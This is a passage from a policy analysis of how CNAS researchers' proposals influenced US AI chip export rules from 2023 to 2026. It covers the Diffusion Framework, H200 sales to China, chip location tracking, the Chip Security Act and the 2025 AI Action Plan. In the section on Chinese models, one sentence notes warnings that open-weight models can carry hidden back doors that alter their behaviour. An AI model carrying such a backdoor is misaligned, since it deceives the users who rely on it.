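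The framework divided countries into three tiers based on the risk of diversion and misuse, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the rules for each tier. Buyers in 18 allied countries could import as many chips as they wanted. China and other embargoed countries would get none. Most of the world was in the middle tier, where ordinary buyers could import the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips per country in total, or 100,000 if their government aligned its export controls with those of the United States. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips did not count towards the cap. A company that met strict security standards could apply for "validated end user" status and buy up to 320,000 chips over two years.

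This was BIS's attempt to stop smuggling through third countries and to keep the most powerful data centres from moving abroad, where the United States would have less control over who used them.

The table compares the framework with what Fist and Grunewald had proposed in the report and the comment.

| Proposal, 2023 to 2024 | January 2025 framework | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Country groups based on diversion risk | Three tiers, based on the risk of diversion and misuse | Close match |
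| Licences or reports only for high-volume exports | Licence exemption for orders up to about 1,700 chips | Close match |
| Explicit strategy for chips, cloud and models | One rule for chips, computing power and model weights | Common idea |
| One-time approval of trustworthy buyers | Validated end users | Common idea |
| Checks on buyers by partner governments | Higher caps for governments that align their export controls | Common idea |
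| Registry of individual chips | None | Not adopted |
| Random inspections of chips | None | Not adopted |

The dates allow for some influence here. The White House said that it had consulted companies, members of Congress and allied governments for ten months before the announcement, so from about March 2024, shortly after BIS received the comment. (The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, objected in SIA (2025) that BIS had written the framework "without formal industry consultation". Both statements could be true if the talks were informal.)

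However, BIS had already sorted countries into similar groups in its October 2023 update, before it received the comment. Close allies needed no licence for the chips, embargoed countries could expect a refusal, and a group in between could expect approval. Fist and Grunewald were therefore asking BIS to refine a system it already had. BIS had also long exempted some low-value shipments from licensing, and had opened its validated end user programme to data centres in October 2024. The national caps were new, but neither document includes them among its main proposals.

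The registry offers a clearer result because it was Fist and Grunewald's most original proposal, and BIS did not adopt it. Instead, BIS chose to count total computing power and planned to subtract exports from each country's allocation. BIS (2025) also required some buyers to certify that they would not pass the chips on. In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, Fang-Wei Lin and Barath Harithas wrote that BIS seemed to rely heavily on buyers' self-reporting, and doubted that it could detect a company using another firm's unused quota. A registry with random inspections would have given BIS an independent check on those reports.

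BIS is not known to have cited the CNAS comment. In the framework's opening discussion of AI's dangers, it cited assessments by the intelligence community and the Department of Homeland Security. But when BIS answered 43 comments on the 2022 rule, it typically attributed points to an unnamed "commenter", so an official could have taken an idea from Fist and Grunewald without publicly crediting them.

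Other specialists knew of CNAS's work. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, for example, cited CNAS on the smuggling that followed the 2022 rule. The passage closely resembles the article by Schneider and colleagues, who had taken those facts from press reports. The citation therefore credits CNAS for other people's reporting, which makes it an imperfect measure even of CNAS's visibility.

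### How CNAS authors judged the framework

*Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion*, a CNAS comment to BIS dated 29 April 2025, endorsed the framework's security aims but criticised its complexity, its very broad use of export controls, and the "substantial concern among international partners" it had caused. The comment urged the Trump administration to balance the restrictions with more effort to promote American chips and AI services abroad, and not to write rules that BIS lacked the capacity to enforce.

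The SIA was much harsher. It called the framework "poorly calibrated" and rejected BIS's statement that the rule would leave most AI technology unaffected. CNAS authors wanted to keep the framework's main restrictions. They recommended similar caps for countries that could overtake the United States in AI, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, while keeping small orders easy everywhere. They also wanted to keep the protections for model weights, which they believed limited what adversaries could do through the cloud. If the administration dropped those protections, they said, it should require cloud companies to check the identity of customers who use enough computing power to train a frontier model, much as Schneider and colleagues had suggested in 2023.

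They also warned that even a short pause in the controls could lead to stockpiling and smuggling. About two weeks later, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it in the meantime. The 2022 and 2023 rules remained in force.

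## Chip sales to China and chip tracking under Trump

Donald Trump's second administration dropped Biden's worldwide limits on AI chips and allowed American companies to sell China much better chips than before. Janet Egan of CNAS argued against such sales, but the administration went ahead. Congress took up tracking exported chips, an idea that people with CNAS ties had helped develop. By early December 2026, a tracking requirement was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill.

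### From the Diffusion Framework to the H200

When the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Framework, officials complained that the framework was too complex and would harm relations with other countries. The CNAS comment had made both criticisms two weeks earlier, but Nvidia and much of the chip industry had been attacking the framework since January. The comment also favored keeping the framework's main restrictions, but the administration did not want to keep them.

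BIS took another 18 months to remove most of the framework from its regulations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At the same time, it also deleted the controls on model weights, which the CNAS comment had asked it to keep.

The administration was slower to settle its policy on chip sales to China. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to stay within the October 2023 limits. The H20 is fairly weak at training models but has plenty of fast memory, which makes it good at running them. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. In July Nvidia announced the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August Trump said the company would pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

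On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20. In 2022 BIS set the limit at 4,800 on a performance measure it still uses. The H200 scores about 15,800 on that measure and the H20 about 2,400.

BIS put the decision into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, it had presumed it would refuse licences to sell such chips to China. It now considers applications case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score too high; the B200, for example, scores about 36,000.

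An exporter may sell a chip to China only if it is already on sale in the United States. The exporter must also certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or take up factory capacity that American customers need. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, prevent unauthorised remote access and keep the chips away from military and intelligence users.

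The total computing power of any one chip model that goes to China also cannot exceed half of what American customers have received of that model. This limit grows with American sales, so it is looser than it may sound. If American customers had received 1 million H200s, Nvidia could apply to sell China up to 500,000.

Trump had said that the government would receive 25% of the sales. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration collects the money as an import tariff. It can do this because the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, have to enter the United States for the laboratory test before they go to China. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25% tariff on chips of this kind, exempting uses such as American data centres but not shipments to China.

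### Would sales keep China dependent?

The administration mainly argued that China would build its own chips faster if it could not buy American ones. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted to the American technology stack". According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), the administration made a similar case for the H200, arguing that sales would increase American companies' market share and that the United States would keep its lead in hardware because the best chips would stay off the Chinese market.

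Egan replied to the addiction argument in *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, published by Just Security in September 2025. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades on CUDA, the software programmers use to run their code on its chips, and she agreed that a company that has built everything on CUDA will find it expensive to leave. But she thought a chip was more like a generator than a power company, because the seller of a generator can't control what the buyer runs on it, and the buyer can add a different make later.

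Egan pointed out that other companies had already reduced their dependence on Nvidia. Google DeepMind now trains its Gemini models on Google's own chips, and Anthropic has moved most of its computing to chips from Amazon and Google. Both did so without the political reasons that Chinese companies have, since Beijing wants those companies to buy domestic chips and Washington has repeatedly cut off their supply. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, was already adapting its models to run on Chinese chips while it trained them on American ones. Egan concluded that sales would add to China's computing power without making it dependent for long.

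The comparison with Anthropic is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic could switch to excellent chips that TSMC made in its most advanced factories. Chinese developers would mostly have to switch to Huawei, whose suppliers cannot buy the best chip-making equipment. Switching would therefore cost them more and take longer, and they would keep buying from Nvidia in the meantime, which is roughly what Lutnick wanted. Egan's stronger point is that Beijing would fund a domestic industry whether or not China could buy American chips.

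China's actions in 2026 mostly support her view. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reported in June that American regulators had approved sales to some Chinese companies, but that the Chinese authorities had not let them buy. Beijing had also told data-centre operators to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. Chinese officials were considering whether to allow H200s for advanced research while developers ran finished models on Chinese chips. That would give China American chips where it needs them most and protect Huawei's market everywhere else.

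(One could take Beijing's reluctance as a sign that Lutnick was right about addiction, since a government that saw no danger of dependence would have let its companies buy. But a customer who knows about the danger and can refuse to buy is a poor target for the strategy.)

By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), an article based on Bloomberg's reporting. The company had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still made $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips. China ended up with fewer H200s than the January rule allowed, as Egan would have wanted, but largely because of Beijing's decisions.

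### Renting instead of selling

Egan had also offered the administration an alternative in CNAS's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), written with Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND. They proposed that American cloud companies keep the chips and rent their computing power to Chinese customers. A chip is "gone forever" once Nvidia has sold it, whereas a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. The United States would also earn money twice, when Nvidia sells the chip to the cloud company and again when the cloud company rents it out. Buyers replace their chips every three or four years, but rental contracts come up for renewal more often, which would give Washington more opportunities to bargain.

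They also thought renting out chips would make it harder for the Chinese military to get computing power through another company, because cloud providers would have to check who their customers were. How much this helps depends on how well the providers check, since a front company can rent chips as well as buy them.

Renting has a more basic limitation, because a developer can download a model it has trained on rented chips and run it in China, and the cloud company cannot take it back. The power to cut off access is therefore more useful against customers who need a lot of computing every day to serve their users than against a laboratory that needs it for one three-month training run. Chinese companies also might not want a service that Washington can end at any time, particularly if Beijing is already telling them not to rely on American chips.

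The two articles appeared after the H20 decision but several months before the H200 decision, so officials had time to consider them. The administration allowed the chips to be sold outright.

BIS then made large-scale renting harder with a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS defines "significant" as a combined score of more than 12 million, equal to about 760 H200s, and it counts data centres that share their work over a network as one. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

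Under the same rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will divert them to China. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt, but the exporter must report the sale.

Parts of the rule resemble older CNAS work. Fist and Grunewald asked BIS in 2024 to group countries by the risk of diversion, and CNAS authors had been writing since 2023 about Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. By late 2026, however, both ideas were common, as the House had passed a bill on remote access and reporters had covered the problem for years. The rule also goes further than the identity checks that CNAS authors preferred in 2023.

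The rule is hard to reconcile fully with Egan and Heim's proposal, because the administration now treats renting chips as a loophole to close, while Egan and Heim saw it as the safer way to do business with China. However, BIS can still grant licences, and the rule seems to leave American companies free to rent out chips in data centres at home, since it covers exports and transfers abroad. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is unusual for an export control. Anyone looking for CNAS's influence on the rule would therefore need to look beyond the Commerce Department.

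### Building controls into the chip

The proposal to track chips has a longer history at CNAS. In January 2024 CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers, which proposed using two kinds of feature on the chip itself to enforce export rules. "Verification" would let a chip's owner prove something about its use, such as how much computing went into training a model, without revealing the data or code. With an "operating licence", the chip would work only while it held a valid digital key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. If smugglers took the chip to China, the key would expire and the chip would stop working.

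Much of the necessary technology already existed. Apple uses similar features to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check that nobody has tampered with chips in its data centres. But companies had not designed these features to withstand a well-funded attacker who can work on the chip in a laboratory. Aarne and colleagues estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make them secure enough. Until then, the government could rely on tamper-evident seals and occasional inspections.

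The CNAS paper recommended that the president set up a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology to get such features into all export-controlled AI chips for data centres. It also proposed rewarding chip companies that developed them, possibly by dropping the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for lower-risk customers in China. In January 2026 BIS dropped that presumption for the H200 but received no such features in return.

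Location checks were not among the report's main recommendations. Aarne worked on them separately with Asher Brass for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that also employed Grunewald. Their 2024 paper proposed a method based on the speed of light.

A trusted server sends a message to the chip, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, which puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. China's southern coast is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. Slow equipment or an indirect route can only make the chip seem further away.

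Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, the Georgetown research centre, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is too imprecise to identify a building, but good enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. A smuggler who extracted the secret key could use an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Owners can also unplug a chip from the network. The server would then receive no replies, and an inspector would have to go and look for the chip.

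### How many chips smugglers took

Grunewald and Fist recommended location checks in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 2025). Their median estimate was that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about a tenth of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, though the share could be anywhere from 1% to 40%.

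They reached these figures by simulating two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy chips in bulk from server makers, and send some of them on to China. They based the inputs on reported cases where they could. Six news outlets had found evidence of large-scale smuggling, including a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 chips. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, whose total stock implied about 100,000 Nvidia H100s.

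The listings are probably the weakest evidence, because several sellers could be advertising the same chips, and Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and likely unreliable. Still, events have supported their basic claim. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that any AI chips had been diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told senators that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He gave the senators no number that could confirm the estimate.

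The paper made six recommendations:

1. Chip companies and their distributors should check buyers more carefully, require the same of firms they sell to, and tell BIS what they are doing.
2. BIS should require notification whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled chip.
3. Chip designers should add software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China, and BIS could make regular proof a condition of export licences.
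4. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies should gather and share information on smuggling, perhaps through a joint team of analysts.
5. Congress should pay whistleblowers and allow private citizens to sue violators on the government's behalf, in return for part of the penalty.
6. Congress should give BIS the $313 million that the White House had requested for 2026, up from $191 million.

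Three of these six recommendations supported proposals that others had already made. The White House had asked for the larger budget, senators had introduced a whistleblower bill in April 2025, and members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May. The notification requirement was a milder version of the chip registry that Fist and Grunewald had proposed in 2023. Open Philanthropy funded the work, as CNAS acknowledges in the full paper.

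### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led a House version the same month. The original bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. The administration also took up the idea in its AI Action Plan that July.

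The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0. The new text gave the department a year. It also replaced the location verification requirement with one for a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The department may choose from several kinds of mechanism and needs to require only one. The table compares the main options with what CNAS authors had proposed.

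| Method | CNAS authors' proposal | Committee text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical checks | Random inspections at short notice (2023) | Periodic on-site audits or inventories, as an option |
| Records and declarations | Registry of every chip (2023); notification of exports and transfers (2025) | Certifications, as an option |
| Signal-based location checks | Software that proves a chip is not in China (2025) | An option |
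| Operating licence that can stop a chip working | Recommended for development (2024) | Not required |

Periodic inspections may be easier to evade than random ones. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out that a company that knows when inspectors are coming can rearrange its chips first. A smuggler could, for instance, borrow chips from another data centre for the day. Fist and Grunewald's 2023 scheme guarded against this. The committee text neither requires nor rules out surprise inspections.

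If the department chose only audits or certifications, the law would not require the technology that made the bill well known. It would then be closer to the proposals in the 2023 smuggling report than to those in the 2025 report, but without the random sampling.

CNAS was only one source of the bill. Foster worked as a physicist and has designed chips, so he had little need for a think tank to explain that a chip could report its location. IAPS had published the most detailed work on the method. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, campaigned for the bill. The House select committee on China also recommended it, as the Washington Examiner noted in an editorial urging Congress to pass the bill.

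The bill therefore counts as a common idea. This may understate the role of Aarne, Fist and Grunewald, who were among the few specialists working on chip tracking before Congress took an interest. All three wrote for CNAS, but they also wrote for other organisations. Grunewald worked at IAPS, and by 2025 Fist had a senior post at the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. The January 2024 report came well before the bill, but its main proposals were broader. The June 2025 paper came out a month after the bill, too late to have inspired it.

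### Objections from industry and elsewhere

Nvidia objected publicly, most fully in August 2025, that building kill switches and back doors into chips would help hackers and make customers distrust American technology. This is a serious objection to the operating licence, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, but a much weaker one to a location check that only answers a server's message. Aarne and colleagues had also ruled out secret monitoring and back doors in 2024.

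The worry about trust had some basis. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained back doors, and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking. The bill gave Beijing a reason to discourage purchases, though Beijing may have wanted one anyway.

The Semiconductor Industry Association also opposed the bill. But Foster says Nvidia told him privately that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible. MIT Technology Review published his account in November 2026, according to a summary by Newsroom America. The account undercuts the claim that the technology is not ready, though it is only one side of a private conversation, and a company can consider a requirement feasible but unwise.

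Nvidia's conduct soon supported Foster. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" (firms that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. It gave no start date. The software can track chips for government audits. The requirement is close to what Grunewald and Fist had recommended to chip companies 17 months earlier, but Nvidia announced it during a smuggling scandal, when Congress was about to legislate.

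Other critics doubt the whole approach. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued in April that AI had outgrown hardware-based policy, so even well-enforced controls would largely fail to slow China. In *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (2026), Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, preferred targeted enforcement and warned against sweeping new restrictions, which he thought would hurt American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors. Chip tracking could arguably count as targeted enforcement, because it is meant to catch illegal shipments and does not ban the sale of more chips.

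### The defence bill

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to attach the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act deals with chip-making equipment.

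With the White House's support, Nvidia had successfully lobbied the year before to keep another chip export bill, the GAIN AI Act, out of the 2025 defence package.

In November 2026, however, news broke that Huang had had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. Lawmakers and advocates said the news made chip legislation more likely, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). Emily Kilcrease and Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS called the scandal a wake-up call for Congress. The scandal probably helped the bill more in a few weeks than any think tank had in the previous year, although it mattered that the bill was already written and had passed a committee unanimously.

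Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first supported the chip bills on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He did so shortly before questioning Huang at a public hearing. In his opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), Scott complained of smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access, all of which CNAS authors had written about in 2023. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also backed the three bills and wanted every exported chip tagged so that officials could tell which country it went to.

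House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills, and Scott's was the last approval they needed, according to Faisal. They had not released the defence bill's final text by 4 December. The agreed version would reportedly direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the department could decide against location checks even if the Chip Security Act becomes law.

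## The 2025 AI Action Plan compared with CNAS's submission

Location checks for exported chips also appear in the AI Action Plan, a list of dozens of measures that the White House published on 23 July 2025. Eight CNAS staff members had sent the White House 17 recommendations for the plan four months earlier, and twelve of them appear in it at least in part. However, other organisations had proposed most of the same measures, and officials left out most of the ideas distinctive to CNAS.

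### The request and the response

President Trump ordered the plan on 23 January 2025, three days into his term. OSTP, the White House science and technology office, led the work. On 6 February it asked for public comment by 15 March, according to the Federal Register (2025). Officials wanted ways to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies, as NITRD, the federal office that collected the responses, put it.

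In the first sentence of CNAS's submission, Chilukuri and colleagues called AI dominance crucial. They offered a "promote and protect approach" to it. CNAS's website dates the submission 17 March, two days after the deadline, but Just Security lists CNAS among the organisations that commented in time, so CNAS probably sent it before publishing it.

The table compares the submission's 17 summary recommendations with the closest passages in the plan. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the plan's text. "Adopted" means the plan includes a measure that does roughly what the submission recommended, and "partly adopted" means it includes a narrower or weaker one. The plan's measures are all recommendations to federal agencies, so most needed a further order, rule or budget to take effect.

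| CNAS recommendation, March 2025 | Nearest passage in the plan | Verdict | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-track secure AI infrastructure | Lighter environmental review for data centres; federal land to build on; no adversaries' technology | Adopted | Common idea |
| Attract top AI talent from around the world | None; the workforce measures are for American workers | Absent | None |
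| Develop a strategy for promoting US AI globally | Commerce Department programme for "full-stack" export packages | Adopted | Common idea |
| Build a system to remove censorship from Chinese open-source models | CAISI tests Chinese models for censorship | Partly adopted | Common idea |
| Establish a president's council on AI | None; a council of agencies' AI officers has a different job | Absent | None |
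| Improve export controls on leading AI chips | Location checks and more monitoring, but no new limits on chips | Partly adopted | Common idea |
| Raise security requirements for AI labs and data centres | Help for companies; standards for military and intelligence data centres | Partly adopted | Common idea |
| Keep assessing open-weight models and be able to protect sensitive capabilities | Tests of frontier models, but developers decide what to release | Partly adopted | Common idea |
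| Strengthen the government's capacity to understand AI | CAISI leads security testing; agencies recruit AI researchers | Adopted | Common idea |
| Use federal expertise for agile, pro-innovation risk management | Test zones for new uses of AI; guidance on agencies' own evaluations | Partly adopted | Common idea |
| Promote research on robustness and reliability | Pentagon-led research on understanding, controlling and hardening models | Adopted | Common idea |
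| Talk regularly with China about AI security | None; measures to counter Chinese influence in international bodies | Absent | None |
| Improve screening by cloud laboratories and gene-synthesis companies | Screening for gene synthesis; funding but no screening for cloud laboratories | Partly adopted | Common idea |
| Make biodefence investments faster and more adaptable | None | Absent | None |
| Issue a political declaration on AI in biotechnology | Criticism of vague international "codes of conduct" | Contradicted | None |
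| Research safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons | Tests of models for biological risks, but no dedicated research on safeguards | Partly adopted | Common idea |
| Speed up military adoption of AI | Training, a virtual proving ground and automation of routine work | Adopted | Common idea |

The plan adopts five of CNAS's recommendations, partly adopts seven, omits four and contradicts one. All twelve full or partial matches are graded as common ideas, the weakest of the three grades of evidence. No official is known to have credited the CNAS submission, and most of the matching recommendations are too general to trace to any one author.

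The general recommendations were also the most likely to appear in the plan. Officials could strengthen the government's capacity to understand AI in many ways, but they could follow the recommendation for a presidential council only by creating one. The CNAS authors made at least five proposals that would have been easy to recognise in the plan, and officials adopted none of these five: the council, the removal of censorship, talks through a named US-China working group, the biotechnology declaration, and screening by cloud laboratories (automated laboratories that customers use remotely).

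Some of the verdicts are debatable. The chip measures would count as adopted if CNAS had wanted only better enforcement. But the plan doesn't cover which chips China may buy, and in the same month the administration promised Nvidia licences to sell the H20 to China.

Officials wrote that the release of open-weight models is "fundamentally up to the developer", which leaves the government little room to protect a dangerous capability once it appears. Caleb Withers, who helped write the CNAS response, was less concerned about this in CNAS's annotated copy of the plan. A 2024 Commerce Department report had found too little evidence to rule future restrictions in or out, and Withers thought the plan arguably left that position intact. He also agreed with officials that the priority for now was to catch up with Chinese open-weight models, which he said were ahead of American ones in both capability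 and use.

### Selling American AI abroad

The plan most clearly matches CNAS's submission on exports. The submission recommended a comprehensive strategy for promoting American AI worldwide. Under the plan, the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose packages that combine chips, models, software, applications and standards. It selects some of the groups, and five other bodies, including the State Department and the Export-Import Bank, help them reach deals with foreign buyers. The deals must meet American security requirements.

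In the annotations, Vivek Chilukuri explained the case for packages. When countries were building 4G and 5G phone networks, Huawei and other Chinese companies often beat Western competitors because they offered financing, hardware, services and support together. He thought the administration had learned this lesson and called the change "overdue". CNAS had a project on the subject, Countering the Digital Silk Road, with case studies of Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya.

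Janet Egan added that American companies concentrate on advancing the frontier and underinvest in practical applications, which many foreign governments want most. China could fill that gap. She also expected a complete package to make countries less likely to build their own AI systems, which is costly and complicated.

Still, this is weak evidence of influence. In March CNAS recommended a strategy, and the summary of that recommendation does not mention packages. In May the administration dropped Biden's limits on foreign sales and announced large AI deals with Gulf states, which Egan herself saw as foreshadowing the plan. By July officials had plenty of reasons unrelated to CNAS to promote exports.

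CNAS researchers also had doubts about how the administration would promote American AI abroad. Chilukuri saw a tension between declaring "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology, since some foreign governments already worried about depending on American cloud companies. He expected partnerships that protected those countries' sovereignty to work better. Geoff Gertz, another CNAS researcher, pointed out that the administration's trade policy had made partners question whether they could trust the United States. Even if the United States copies China's sales method, foreign buyers may decline if they fear that Washington will use their dependence against them.

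### Censorship in Chinese models

CNAS's most unusual idea was for the government, alone or with private partners, to run a system to "rapidly remove censorship from Chinese open source AI". Anyone can modify an open model, so an American organisation could take a new Chinese one, train it to answer questions that Beijing wants it to avoid, and release the result.

The American AI search company Perplexity had already done this once. In February 2025 it released a modified version of DeepSeek's R1 model. According to Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the company trained the model further and then tested it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and other AI models judged how often it still evaded questions or sanitised its answers. Perplexity also checked that the model had not become worse at maths and reasoning. The CNAS proposal would have made this kind of work routine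 and given it official support.

The plan includes only the testing. CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, would study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and publish its findings where appropriate. Michael Depp, who co-wrote the March response, called this "a great first step". He wanted the government to also support companies, non-profits and hobbyists who release uncensored versions of the models, and said that this mirrored the March recommendation. His note is the only one in the annotated plan that mentions the March response.

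Testing Chinese models for censorship is a common idea. Concern about DeepSeek was widespread by March, and a centre that tests models could easily have thought of such tests on its own.

Officials did not explain why they went no further. One possible reason is that the plan is meant to help American open models become global standards, and a free, officially supported version of DeepSeek would compete with them. Removing censorship also leaves other risks. The Institute for Progress (IFP) warned in its own response that open models can contain back doors, which are hidden changes that alter a model's behaviour, and that nobody can reliably detect them. Government backing might lead people to trust a model more than they should. But people who choose Chinese models for their low price and quality will use them anyway, and would be better off with an uncensored version.

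### What officials rejected or left out

CNAS proposed a declaration on AI in biotechnology, presumably with something like the 2023 declaration on military AI in mind. This conflicted directly with the plan, in which officials wrote that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or "vague 'codes of conduct'" with cultural agendas at odds with American values.

Depp noted that the United States had itself proposed many vague codes of conduct, including the 2023 declaration. He saw the passage as a change of tone more than of policy, because Washington had long been sceptical of enforceable rules from bodies like the United Nations. That is right about binding rules, but the CNAS proposal was for a voluntary text, which previous administrations had liked and this one was mocking. Officials did want allies to adopt American-style screening of gene-synthesis orders, so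 they shared some of the CNAS authors' aims in biosecurity, but they didn't want to pursue them through a declaration.

The plan includes no proposal for talks with China. This omission is weaker evidence of disagreement with CNAS, since a government can hold talks without announcing them in a plan about domestic policy and exports. But the plan refers to China only as a rival, whose AI models should be tested, whose access to technology should be restricted and whose influence in international bodies should be countered.

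The plan's omission of foreign talent is more informative, because CNAS was not the only group to raise the subject. IFP devoted one of its 12 recommendations to it and listed more than ten measures, from faster visa processing to green cards for AI workers. It noted that most AI researchers with PhDs in the United States were born abroad and that immigrants had founded 66% of the top AI start-ups. The plan has three long passages on the workforce but does not discuss immigration.

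Sam Howell of CNAS wrote in the annotations that the focus had also shifted from the skills needed to build AI, under Biden, to the skills needed to use it. She thought this made sense, but that the country still needed more engineers and data scientists. Two think tanks favoured measures to attract foreign talent and the economic case was strong, so an administration that wanted more immigration could easily have added them to the plan, but the Trump administration did not want more immigration.

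### What other respondents wanted

The government received 10,068 responses, by NITRD's count. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee background paper for a congressional hearing, states that the plan incorporates feedback from more than 10,000 comments, but this does not show which ones mattered. Two detailed responses are useful for comparison, one from Anthropic (2025) and one from IFP, the think tank that Tim Fist joined after leaving CNAS.

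| Proposal | CNAS authors | IFP | Anthropic | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for data centres and power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government testing of models for security risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger security at AI companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Stronger chip export controls | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Research on reliability or interpretability | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
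| Faster military adoption | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign AI talent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Strategy for promoting US AI abroad | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gene-synthesis screening | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Removing Chinese censorship | Yes | No | No | No |
| Presidential council, talks with China, biotechnology declaration | Yes | No | No | No |

The plan includes at least part of each of the four proposals that the three organisations shared. Of the proposals that only the CNAS authors made, officials took up those on exports and gene-synthesis screening.

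The screening measure continued a policy that Biden had begun and Trump had kept in a May 2025 order. Two weeks before the plan came out, Weathers (2025), in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, praised that order for making it harder to obtain the genetic material for deadly pathogens. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, had also urged OSTP in March to prioritize safeguards for AI in biology. CNAS's one clear addition was a proposal to extend screening to cloud laboratories, which officials left out of the plan.

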